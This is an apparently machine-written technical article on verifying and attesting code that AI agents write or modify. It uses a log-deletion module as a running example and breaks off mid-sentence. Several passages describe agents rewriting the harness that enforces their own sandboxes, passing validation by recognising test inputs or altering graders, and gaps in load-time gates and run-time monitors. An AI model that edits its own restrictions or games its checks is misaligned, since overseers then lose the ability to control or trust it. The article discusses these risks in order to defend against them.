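# Formal verification and cryptographic attestation of code that AI agents write or modify

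## Background: how an agent replaces part of its own code

Formal verification uses a machine-checkable proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. Cryptographic attestation uses signed evidence to establish which program a file contains, who produced it and what is running on a machine. Engineers developed both for software that people write. Some AI agents now add to their own tools or rewrite parts of the program that runs them, and often no person reads the change before it takes effect. Verification and attestation can answer different questions about such code before it runs, but neither can answer every question that matters.

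### Agents, harnesses and modules

A language model only produces text. To delete a file or search a database, it needs an ordinary program around it, called a harness, which reads the model's output, carries out the actions specified there, and feeds the results back as new input. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent by the equation "Agent = Model + Harness". Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, Claude Code and Codex, are harnesses.

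*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions of a harness: running the loop of model and tool calls, providing tools, assembling each input to the model, keeping memory between sessions, shortening the history when it grows too long, dividing work among subagents, and enforcing boundaries such as sandboxes, permissions and approvals. Because the harness enforces these boundaries, an agent that can freely modify its harness may also be able to change its own restrictions.

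A module is any piece of the agent's code that the harness can load separately, such as a tool, a plugin or a part of the harness itself. Harnesses differ in how finely they divide into modules. The one in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) has four slots, each a file or set of files with its own version history: the system prompt, workflow hooks that supply guidance at particular points in a task, a memory of lessons, and the code of the tools. Because prompts and lessons are text for the model to read, Wei and colleagues separate changes to "interpreted state" from changes to executable code. Formal verification works only on changes to executable code, because a reworded instruction can change what an agent does only through the model, and nobody can prove much about how a model will respond to a sentence.

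*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes a system in which a model edits the executable code of the harness that runs it. The model first works through a batch of tasks and then, in a fresh session, reads the complete records of those runs and edits the harness. The harness starts as a single 49-line Python file with a short prompt, one tool for shell commands and a minimal loop. The model may change anything except a fixed interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run. In the first run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the file grew to 430 lines after five rounds and gained code for truncating long outputs, compacting the history and having work reviewed independently.

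Other agents keep the harness unchanged and add tools to it. Wei and colleagues describe DSH Everything, a plugin that lets Codex generate tools during a job and keep them for later jobs. Given a simulated office workload of spreadsheets from different company regions, Codex wrote one tool to look up values in batches and another to summarise them. Wei and colleagues call this process self-evolution and reserve "self-improvement" for gains shown by comparison, since an agent can replace its own code without getting better.

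### The log-deletion module

Consider an agent that runs for months and leaves log files behind. One of its tools clears out the old ones:

```
LOG_DIR = "/agent/logs"

function delete_old_logs(days):
    cutoff = now() - days
    deleted = 0
    for file in files_directly_in(LOG_DIR):
        if deleted == 100: break
        if file.name ends with ".log" and file.last_changed < cutoff:
            delete(file)
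            deleted = deleted + 1
    return deleted
```

A specification is a precise statement of what code must do or must never do. For this module it reads as follows. Whatever whole number of days the caller gives, from 1 upwards, and whatever the disk holds when the call begins:

- every file that the call deletes is a log file directly inside `LOG_DIR`, and its last change came more than that number of days before the call;
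- the call deletes at most 100 files;
- the call changes nothing else, so it touches no other file, opens no network connection and starts no other program;
- if the call returns after fewer than 100 deletions, no log file that was old enough at the start remains.

Without the clause about leftovers, a module that does nothing would pass. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) shows what happens when someone omits the clause that nothing else changes. A user asks for the deletion of foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model produces a plan that deletes every file matching `*.txt`, because that plan is shorter. If the specification requires only that foo.txt and bar.txt are absent afterwards, the plan satisfies it. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, a clause requiring every file outside the request to stay unchanged, which makes the plan fail verification. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified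 this kind of anomaly, known as the frame problem, in 1969.

Now the agent rewrites the module to run faster on large directories. Suppose the new version first collects all the old log files and then deletes them in batches of 64, with one request to the operating system per batch. It compares its count with the limit only between batches. In a directory with 200 old log files, the count after the first batch is 64, which is under the limit, so the module deletes a second batch and stops at 128 deletions. The new code is faster, and a hurried reader would probably approve it, but it violates the specification.

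### From the edit to the loaded file

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a self-modification into four stages: diagnosing a failure, proposing a patch, validating it and deploying it. For the log module, the diagnosis comes from records of earlier runs, which show clean-up calls taking too long. The model then requests an edit, and the harness writes the new text to a file in the agent's workspace. At this point the old version still handles every call, and the only control on the edit is the ordinary one over which files the agent may write.

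Validation usually means running the candidate in a sandbox on some tasks and comparing its results with its predecessor's. If the candidate does well enough, its file replaces the old one where the harness loads its tools. The next time the harness starts, it reads the new file, turns it into running code and offers it to the model as a tool. From then on, a call to `delete_old_logs` runs the agent's version.

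A load-time check is a test that a module must pass immediately before the harness turns its file into running code. The check must examine the file without executing it. In Python, for example, importing a file executes every top-level statement, so a harness that imports a module to inspect it has already run it. After loading, the harness can still check individual calls, for example by counting deletions and refusing the 101st. Such run-time checks complement a load-time check, but they stop a call partway through its work and catch only the violations that someone arranged to watch for.

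One precedent is eBPF, a mechanism that lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel while it runs. The kernel checks each program at load time, using a verifier that tries to prove the code will terminate without crashing, and rejects any program it finds unsafe (Trail of Bits, *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier*, 2023). *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) applies the same approach to agents, which write policies for their own execution and may load only those that a verifier has passed.

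Gates in self-modifying harnesses can be much lighter than that. Xu's gate requires an edit to touch only the harness, change something besides the agent's notes, and add no more than a set number of lines (500 in the first round, falling to 100 in the fifth). The new version must also complete one full task with a mock model in place of the real one. If an edit fails, the old version stays in use. These checks are sensible, but the log module that deletes 128 files would very likely pass them all. Plugin systems with declared interfaces check a little more, since the harness can confirm that a replacement has the inputs and outputs the interface declares. But Wei and colleagues caution that interface contracts do not establish that a component is isolated or safe to admit.

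A gate can measure the wrong thing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) models each candidate update as having a usefulness score and a separate authorisation condition, which the update must meet before the agent adopts it. The new log module's speed raises its usefulness score but does not count towards its authorisation. Meeting the condition shows only that the update complies with the controls the condition represents, and those controls may leave out things the user cares about.

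The gate also has to be somewhere the agent cannot edit. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, so that the agent cannot pass by altering the grader. This matters more when an agent can rewrite more of itself. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes "hyperagents" in which the component that produces modifications is part of the same editable program as the component that does the tasks, and can also rewrite itself.

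A harness can sometimes limit the harm from a bad module by going back to the old one. But *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change can destroy the information needed to reverse it. If an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the new configuration contains only the 60, so the change can't be undone unless someone recorded the 30 beforehand. Similarly, restoring the previous module is quick, but it does not bring back the 28 log files that the faster one should have left alone.

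### Why tests leave the question open

Testing runs the module on chosen inputs and checks what happens. Meijer repeats the old maxim that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. A directory of 200 log files, each either old or recent, can be in 2²⁰⁰ states, even ignoring file names, links and odd dates, and a test suite samples only a handful of them. If the largest directory in the suite holds 40 old files, the module never gets near the limit, so the tests miss the batching fault.

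The tested sample can also be biased when an agent writes the code. An agent that revises a module until the tests pass is selecting for passing, and a version can pass by recognising the directory the tests use. When scoring agents, Xu guards against this by placing the reference answers and grading tests in the environment only after the agent has finished, and by having a script scan the records afterwards for suspicious behaviour. However, Wei and colleagues note that once validation tasks have influenced which edits survive, they are no longer independent evidence about those edits, even if the agent never saw the tasks.

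They also calculate how closely a change measured on fresh tasks would match the true change in average loss, where loss runs from 0 (success) to 1 (failure). Suppose m new tasks are drawn independently of how the agent built its candidates, and at most K candidates are compared with the current version in each of T rounds. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true change in average loss exceeds the measured change by no more than √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m). For a single candidate, 1,000 fresh tasks and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is about 0.077. The bound helps in deciding whether an edit improves average performance, but it can't show that a limit holds on every call, since a case such as a directory with 200 old files may be so rare that it barely affects the average.

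### Two questions about one file

Verification addresses what the code can do. A checker takes the module and its specification and tries to prove that the specification holds for every input, including those no tester thought of. The checker may do all the reasoning itself, or, in proof-carrying code, the author supplies a proof and the loader only has to check it. The faster log module should fail a check of the 100-file limit, and the check should not delete anything.

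Attestation addresses which code a file contains, who made it and what is now running, none of which a proof shows. A checker may approve one file while the harness, through a mistake or an attack, loads another. The basic tool for preventing this is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits whatever the file's length. Changing the 100 in the log module to 1000 gives an entirely different hash, and in practice no one can find a different file with the same hash. The checker can therefore record the hash of the file it approved, and the harness can recompute the hash of the file it is about to load. If the hashes match, the files are identical, byte for byte.

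A digital signature identifies who signed a file, which a hash alone cannot do. It relies on two linked keys. The signer uses a private key, kept secret, to compute a value from the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that this value came from that private key and belongs to that hash. If the file is altered, it no longer matches its signature. Hardware can also sign statements, and remote attestation uses this to report to someone elsewhere which code a machine has loaded.

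Signing a program is separate from reviewing what it does, as Shirudo, an open-source project that Cisco and OpenAI launched in November 2026, shows in practice. AI agents help to write small protective programs for the Linux kernel. According to the slides by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, *shirudo*, an operator signs each program before it goes out to machines, and a security chip maintains a signed history of operations. The agents here patch other people's systems rather than themselves, but the signing problem is the same. Cruzado, in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security*, advises users to decide separately who reviews a program's behaviour, who holds the signing key and who approves deployment, because the host can learn from the signature only that an authorised key signed the program. An operator could sign the log module that deletes 128 files, and every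 machine would accept the signature as valid.

Every proof or signature relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold and that the guarantee does not itself establish. For a proof about the log module, that includes the checker, the implementation of the programming language, the operating system's delete operation and the clock. If the clock runs a year fast, the module will delete last week's logs without violating anything in the proof. A signature depends on the secrecy of the private key and on the software that checks it. In a working system, the trusted base can be large. For its agent runtime, *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) lists a proof kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, several programs such as Git, a bundle of certificate authorities, the settings and ledger that record what each agent may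 do, the model provider's interface, and the human who grants the permissions. It treats the model itself and everything the model reads as untrusted.

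## Which properties can be settled before code runs

Even if everything in its trusted base works, no load-time check can answer every question about every module. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved this for any property that depends only on what programs do when they run, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. (Rice worked with programs that list sets of numbers, but the theorem holds for program behaviour in general.) The theorem applies to whether a module ever deletes a file outside `/agent/logs`, but not to whether its text contains the word "delete", which a simple search can settle.

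### Why a perfect checker cannot exist

The proof for file deletion rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If a program H could, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. So when D is given its own text, it loops if H returns that it halts, and halts if H returns that it loops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

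Now take any P and x and build this module around them:

```
function tidy():
    run P on x in an interpreter that has no access to files
    delete("/home/user/thesis.txt")
```

P cannot touch a file, so the module deletes something outside its directory exactly when P halts on x. Suppose there were a perfect checker that always finishes, accepts every module that stays inside its directory and rejects every module that doesn't. Anyone could then solve the halting problem by writing `tidy` for a given P and x and giving the text to the checker, without running it. The checker would reject the module if P halts on x and accept it if P runs forever. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, there is no perfect checker.

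The same construction works for opening a network connection or any other forbidden act. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), use the example of a program that must never write to the boot sector of a disk. They also show that some questions about behaviour can be answered completely before loading. For example, a checker can decide whether a program stops within 100 steps, because the program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time and the checker can try every input of that length.

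A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so this is impractical.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always finishes and is never wrong. A useful checker gives up part of that.

The checker is usually sound, meaning that it never accepts code that violates the property but may reject code that satisfies it. For example, it might accept a deletion only if it can prove that the file came from a listing of `LOG_DIR`. It would then reject `tidy` whatever P was, even if P never halts and the module is harmless. It would also reject a log module that reads the directory's name from a settings file, even if that file always holds the right name. Hamlen and colleagues give a cruder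 example, in which a checker ensures that programs eventually stop by accepting only those that stop within 100 steps, and so rejects every program that stops later.

Alternatively, the harness can accept only programs in a restricted language. If the language has no unbounded loops or recursion, every program in it halts, and nobody can put an arbitrary P inside `tidy`. Or the language might offer a single delete operation that takes a bare file name and always acts inside `LOG_DIR`. No program in that language can delete anything elsewhere, so the harness doesn't need to check each program for that property. eBPF and WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, restrict programs to make checking feasible.

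The third possibility is for the author to supply a proof. Searching for a proof may never end, but checking a finished one only requires going through its steps mechanically. Some correct modules will go unproved, and the author has to simplify them or give up. Rice remarked that there would be "special methods for particular functions". Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle for a self-modifying agent than for a virus scanner, which has to classify any program it receives. The agent can keep rewriting its module until it can supply a proof that the checker accepts.

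### Safety, liveness and hyperproperties

Properties also differ in what it takes to violate them. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes each run of a program as a trace, the sequence of states it passes through, and builds on definitions by Leslie Lamport and by Bowen Alpern and Schneider. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a definite step and nothing later can repair it. "The call deletes at most 100 files" is a safety property because the 101st deletion violates it, whatever the program does next. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so an unfinished run never violates it, because the good thing may still happen. "Every call returns" is a liveness property.

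Alpern and Schneider proved that any property of individual runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. To prove safety, one finds a condition that holds at the start and every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of directory entries left to examine.

All four clauses of the log module's specification are safety properties, including the clause about leftovers, which a call violates at the moment it returns too early. A module that loops forever and deletes nothing therefore satisfies the whole specification. A fifth clause, that every call returns, would rule out such a module. In practice, "every call returns within ten seconds" may be a better clause. It is a safety property because a violation is visible once ten seconds have passed.

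Some requirements concern several runs together, and Clarkson and Schneider call these hyperproperties. Suppose the log files contain passwords, and the number that `delete_old_logs` returns must reveal nothing about them. Checking this requires comparing two runs on directories with the same file names and dates but different contents, and the returned numbers must match. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the general form of this requirement, noninterference, under which the actions of privileged users must not change what others can observe. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, since one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

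Let T be the set of all runs a program can produce. A property of individual runs is a set P of acceptable runs, and the program satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set **H** of acceptable sets of runs, and the program satisfies it if T ∈ **H**.

This difference matters when an agent replaces a module. If every run of the new version was already possible with the old one, the new set of runs is a subset of T, so it still lies within P and every safety and liveness property of the old module carries over. But a subset of T need not belong to **H**. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs that the old system could have produced, yet it leaks the secret. Similarly, if the old log module may delete files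 in any order, a new version could choose the order according to the bits of a password, and anyone watching the directory could learn the password.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

A harness can also leave a question open at load time and stop the module if it is about to do something forbidden. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps taken so far and can only terminate the program. Let p(r) mean that run r is acceptable. The policy must then meet three conditions:

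- A program complies exactly when p(r) holds for each of its runs separately, because the monitor sees only one run.
- If p fails for an unfinished run, it fails for every continuation of that run. The monitor cannot know whether later steps would put things right, and the program might end before they come.
- If p fails for a run, it already fails after some finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment to act.

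A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Rules about who may access which file qualify, as does "nobody waits more than 30 seconds", but "nobody waits for ever" does not. Information flow fails the first condition. Schneider notes that monitors described as preventing leaks enforce some stricter safety property. One of his examples is a two-state monitor that forbids a program from sending messages once it has read a file. This stops the program from sending out what it has read, but it also blocks harmless messages.

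Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, and only those for which it can compute whether the run so far is acceptable. Hamlen and colleagues found that some policies meet both conditions and still can't be enforced by any monitor.

A monitor is enough for `tidy`. The harness runs the module and, if P halts, blocks the deletion that follows, so it never has to predict whether P will halt. In practice, though, run-time checks slow the program down, and they may catch a violation late, when half the work has to be undone. A monitor would stop the faster log module only after its first batch, leaving 64 files deleted and the job unfinished.

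A harness can also rewrite a module before loading it. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a directory containing a file whose existence is secret, so a program must behave as it would if the file were absent. Deciding whether a program meets this policy is harder than the halting problem, and a monitor cannot enforce it. But a rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that every directory listing it requests omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the file is hidden from all others, so the rewriter doesn't have to determine which programs would have ignored it.

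### Property classes, from easiest to hardest

The table lists common requirements in rough order of difficulty. The order can vary by program. For example, proving a small function correct may be easier than proving a time bound for a complicated one.

| Property | Usual method | Cost | What the log-deletion module would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and memory safety | A type checker, or a language that guards every memory access | Low; mostly automatic | A suitable language |
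| Bounded time and memory | Limits on loops, a proof that some quantity keeps falling, or a run-time meter | Low to moderate; some good loops fail | A bound that depends on the directory's size |
| Confinement to listed resources | Capability tokens (unforgeable values that code must hold in order to act), or static analysis | Moderate; every route to a resource needs a guard | A token for listing and deleting files in `LOG_DIR`, and no other token |
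| Information flow | Tracking of labelled data, or a proof that compares two runs | Moderate to high; tracking raises false alarms | A proof that file contents do not affect the result or the choice of files |
| Functional correctness | A full specification and a proof, with solvers doing much of the work | High; annotations can outgrow the code | The specification, a model of the file system and a loop invariant |
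| Protocol and concurrent behaviour | Exploring every ordering of events in a simplified model, or a proof that covers them all | High; the orderings multiply quickly | A lock, or an assumption about what other programs do during a call |
| Timing leaks | Constant-time coding and measurement, or a proof about a model of the processor | High; depends on the hardware | Usually nothing; padding of each call if the directory's contents are secret |
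| "Does no harm" | None; specific prohibitions stand in for it | No meaningful estimate | Knowledge of who may need the logs, and for what |

A type-safe program never applies an operation to the wrong kind of data, and a memory-safe program never reads or writes memory it is not allowed to use. Even for these properties, systems that check code before loading it often leave some checks for run time. Meijer points out that Java and .NET verify types in advance but check each array index when the program uses it.

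It is hard to set a time bound for the log module. The limit of 100 applies to deletions but not to the search for old logs, and a directory may hold ten million recent files. Capping the number of entries examined would conflict with the clause about leftovers, because the module could return before it had found every old log. Either the time limit has to grow with the directory, or the specification has to change. The faster version has a similar problem with memory, because it collects all the old files before deleting any.

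*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies confinement to skills, which are third-party extensions for agents. Its tool, SkillFortify, assigns each resource one of four access levels (none, read, write or admin) and computes an upper estimate of what a skill can reach. If the estimate stays within what the skill declares, a theorem guarantees that the skill cannot exceed its declaration, provided the model of its behaviour is accurate. In a test on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, SkillFortify flagged no benign skills, and its reported scores imply that it missed 20 malicious ones. Confinement cannot identify every malicious skill, because a skill that declares network access and then misuses it stays within its declaration.

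Practical tools check information flow by tracing labelled data from a source to a destination. In Meijer's example, nothing from `fetch_email` may reach the body of a message to an outside address. In Bhardwaj's test, this kind of analysis caught no skill that simple pattern matching had missed. The malicious skills in the collection may have been easy to recognise, so the result is weak evidence about attacks designed to evade patterns. A stronger method runs two copies of the program side by side with different secrets and proves that their public outputs always agree, which reduces a question about two runs to a safety property of one combined run.

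Functional correctness means that the code does everything its specification requires. For the original log module, the proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and that each pass preserves. The invariant would be that `deleted` equals the number of files deleted so far and is at most 100, that every deleted file was an old log, and that no old log remains among the files already examined. The loop stops when it reaches 100 deletions or runs out of files, and in both cases the invariant implies that the code meets the specification. No such proof exists for the faster version, because a batch can push its count above 100.

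*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote under Philipp's supervision in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. Most of the collection is proven free of run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds accesses. Proofs of functional correctness cover only the simpler cryptographic functions, some parsing code and a hash map that a person wrote. The hash map needed 5,039 proof obligations for about 1,800 lines of code. The software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, needed 1,190 for about 3,800 lines, but only to exclude run-time errors. The hash map therefore needed roughly nine times as many obligations per line, but the programs are very different, so this ratio shouldn't be generalized.

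None of Philipp's protocol software has a proof that the protocol itself works correctly or is secure. Such a proof must cover the messages between machines and the order in which they arrive, and checking one procedure at a time doesn't cover these. Even the log module has a concurrency problem. Another program could write to an old log after the module reads the log's date but before the module deletes the file. The module would then delete a log that had just changed, which violates the first clause. A proof must either assume that no other program does this or rely on a lock that prevents it.

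Timing leaks are hard to verify because functional specifications usually leave out time. A function can return the right answer on every input and still take longer for some secret keys than for others. Philipp's agents used two testing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to look for such differences, and he classes the results as validated, not proven. A proof is possible under a model that requires, for example, that the sequence of branches and memory addresses not depend on the secret, but it covers only the leaks that the model represents.

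"Does no harm" is at the bottom of the table because nobody has an agreed formal statement of it. A specification has to sort runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones using things the checker can represent, such as files, messages and times. Hamlen and colleagues point out that no enforcement mechanism can help if the relevant events are not observable. Whether deleting a log does harm depends on facts the checker cannot observe. The file may be the only record of a break-in, or it may be rubbish, and the module performs the same steps in both cases. A rule such as "the call deletes nothing that anyone will need" would require a definition of "need" that covers future people and purposes, and people disagree about which losses count and what benefits outweigh them. Even for information flow, a much narrower idea, Clarkson and Schneider say that no definition is universally accepted. Engineers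 can, however, turn particular harms into precise prohibitions, such as never deleting a file marked as evidence, and prove that the code obeys them.

### Code and neural network weights

These methods all apply to a module's code. Verifying the behaviour of the model that calls the module is a separate problem, because that behaviour depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

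Unlike some ordinary code, a neural network always finishes, because its calculation on an input of fixed size is a fixed sequence of arithmetic. The difficulty in verifying it is the amount of computation required, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The most studied property is local robustness, which means that the network assigns the same label to every image within a small distance ε of an image it labels correctly. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, checking this property is decidable but NP-complete. Each unit can be on or off, so n units give up to 2ⁿ cases, and complete methods take exponential time in the worst case.

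To avoid checking every case, verifiers compute bounds on what the network can output. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and then z = y₁ + y₂. The simplest method tracks a separate range for each value. This gives a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore −4 to 4 for z. But z = 2x₁, so it actually lies between −2 and 2. The simple method is sound, but it cannot prove that z stays below 3. Better methods track how the values depend on the inputs, and if the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem into cases.

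Memory then becomes the limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs take about 4 GB, not counting the verifier's own data. By splitting the weights across two graphics processors, they cut peak memory on wide networks by 34 to 39 per cent and completed a proof for a classifier of small photographs.

Neural network verification is still an open problem, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). The competition ran 13 tools on cloud machines whose largest graphics processor had 24 GB of memory. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need about 2,000 GB for its weights. Rounding is a problem even for small networks, because many verifiers model exact real arithmetic while the networks run on rounded numbers. The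 organisers therefore re-ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, but acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results in another.

Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of V tokens (words or pieces of words) allows on the order of Vⁿ texts of up to n tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ texts of up to ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a sound verifier that can only query the model may in the worst case have to try every input, so practical verification needs a narrow set of inputs with a structure it can exploit.

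*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) shows how few properties can currently be settled in advance. At the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, it verifies only one behaviour, closing a quotation. The proof covers a declared set of inputs, and a counterexample exists outside that set. The proof also applies to a specially constructed version of the model, so the original's own mechanism remains unverified. This work does not come close to proving how a frontier model will behave in general.

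A proof about a module can still hold when a model calls it, provided the proof treats the model's output as arbitrary. The log module's specification covers every positive whole number of days, so it holds whether the model chooses sensibly, makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. Less can be proved when the module leaves more to the model. If a tool runs any shell command the model writes, it may still be possible to prove that the tool is confined, but little can be proved about what it does within those limits.

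## How a loader checks code, with and without a proof

WebAssembly and eBPF restrict programs enough for a loader to check them quickly without help from the author. With proof-carrying code, the author does the hard reasoning and supplies a proof, so the loader can verify properties it could not work out alone.

### WebAssembly: one pass over the types

WebAssembly instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and put their results back on it. To check a module, the loader goes through the instructions once, keeping a stack of types in place of the values:

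```
i32.const 5     types on the stack: i32
i32.const 7     types on the stack: i32, i32
i32.add         types on the stack: i32
```

Here `i32` means a 32-bit integer. If the second line pushed a floating-point number, `i32.add` would get an operand of the wrong type and the loader would reject the module.

A loop's body has to be checked only once, however many times the loop will run. The procedure in WebAssembly's *Validation Algorithm* keeps a second stack that records which types must be on the operand stack at the start and end of each block of code. Every jump back to the start of a loop must leave the types recorded for that point, so the check of the body holds for every iteration.

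This procedure accepts exactly the modules that follow the typing rules. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the rules concern a program's text. They also exclude some harmless code. For example, the instruction `unreachable` stops the program, so the code directly after it never runs. The loader still rejects the module if that code treats a 32-bit number as a 64-bit one.

The typing rules don't ensure that every memory access is within bounds, because a module may compute addresses in its own array of bytes while it runs. Accessing an address outside the array causes a trap, which ends execution immediately. Version 3.0 of the standard moves some run-time checks to load time (Rossberg, 2025). References now have types that give the exact shape of the value they refer to, so a program can safely call a function through a reference without a type or bounds check at run time.

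Confinement is probably the more useful property for an agent's module. According to the core specification from W3C (2025), the web standards body, a module can affect its surroundings only by calling functions that the host supplies. The file lists the functions the module imports, so a harness can check the list and choose what to supply before any of the module's code runs. It must choose before set-up, when a module's start function, if it has one, runs automatically.

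The harness might give the log module only two functions, one that lists the files in `LOG_DIR` with their dates and one that deletes a file there, given its bare name. Both functions are part of the trusted base. If the delete function accepted `../thesis.txt` as a bare name, the module could delete a file outside `LOG_DIR` without breaking any WebAssembly rule.

Validation doesn't enforce the limit of 100 deletions either. The typing rules allow code to call the delete function a thousand times or to loop forever. W3C also warns that WebAssembly code may be vulnerable to side-channel attacks on the hardware, which typing doesn't prevent.

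### The eBPF verifier: ranges along each path

An eBPF program runs inside the Linux kernel, where a bad memory access could crash the machine or expose another user's data. Before the program runs, its loader therefore checks whether every memory access will stay in bounds by working out what values each variable can take.

The Linux kernel documentation page *eBPF verifier* describes how the verifier checks a program in two steps. The verifier first examines how the instructions connect and rejects programs that contain loops or unreachable instructions, though newer versions accept loops that the verifier can follow to their end. It then simulates the program one instruction at a time along each path. At every step, it records what each register (a slot in the processor that holds one value) may contain.

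The record shows whether a register contains an ordinary number or a pointer, and what the pointer refers to. The verifier treats the sum of two pointers as an ordinary number, which the program may not use as an address. For numbers, the verifier tracks the smallest and largest possible values and which bits are certain. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) lists five pieces of information tracked for each value: the certain bits, and four ranges that cover its signed and unsigned readings at 32 and 64 bits.

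Suppose a program reads a byte from a network packet and uses it to pick an entry from a buffer with 64 one-byte entries, numbered 0 to 63:

```
x = packet[12]      x is between 0 and 255
x = x & 63          x is between 0 and 63
y = buffer[x]       accepted
```

The operation `&` keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers. In binary, 63 is 00111111, so the result can't exceed 63 and the access is safe for every possible packet. If the program uses 127 instead, x can be anything up to 127, and the verifier rejects the program because entries 64 to 127 don't exist. It does so even if every packet on that network has a value below 64 in that position. The author can fix this by adding a test that returns early when x is above 63. The verifier then lowers the maximum to 63 on the path that continues.

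The first line needs its own length check. Before a program can read byte 12, it must compare the packet's length with the number of bytes it needs, because the verifier permits reads only within the length that the program has confirmed.

The bit record can hold facts that a range can't. For example, a byte masked with 60 (binary 00111100) lies between 0 and 60, and its last two bits are always zero, so it is a multiple of four. The verifier uses such facts to check alignment, the requirement that some memory accesses start at a multiple of their own size.

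Following every path separately would take too long, since 20 independent branches in a row produce about a million paths. The verifier therefore compares each new state with earlier ones at the same instruction. If it has already accepted the rest of the program for any x between 0 and 63, and another path arrives with x between 5 and 10, it can skip the rest of that path.

According to *Keel* (2026), a program that passes the check should be memory-safe and stop on every input. It may also call only the kernel functions permitted for its type of program. Passing doesn't establish that the program does its job, since a monitoring program that counts the wrong packets can also pass.

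### Correct programs that the eBPF verifier refuses

Suppose x lies between 0 and 63 and the program computes y = 63 − x. Then y also lies between 0 and 63, and x + y is always 63. But the verifier tracks the ranges of x and y separately, so it can establish only that the sum is at most 126, and it rejects `buffer[x + y]`. *Keel* identifies this separate tracking as a cause of safe programs being rejected. The simplest method of bounding a neural network's output loses precision in the same way.

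The eBPF verifier often rejects safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 commits in which developers of well-known eBPF projects had changed a program to get it past the verifier. In all 72, the original program was safe. The verifier also limits how complex a program can be, so the developers of BMC, which speeds up a widely used caching system, had to split their code into seven programs.

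Whether a program passes can also depend on the compiler. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives the example of a function that adds one to a number taken from the program's input. The source is correct, but when it is compiled without optimisation, the verifier reports an invalid memory access. The error message gives the instruction where verification stopped, but the program lost the information the verifier needed at some earlier point, and the developer has to work backwards through a log to find that point. An agent that rewrites its own module would face the same problem.

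Refusing safe code wastes time, but a fault in the verifier can let unsafe code through. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* examines cases where the verifier's records are contradictory, such as a minimum above the maximum. Suppose the recorded bits of x show that it is even, and the program then tests whether x equals 5. No value of x can satisfy the branch where they are equal. If the verifier doesn't detect this, it may go on to adjust ranges that describe no possible value, although its later calculations assume that at least one value is always possible.

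### Proof-carrying code, step by step

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced proof-carrying code. The host can be an operating system, a server or an agent's harness, and the procedure has five steps:

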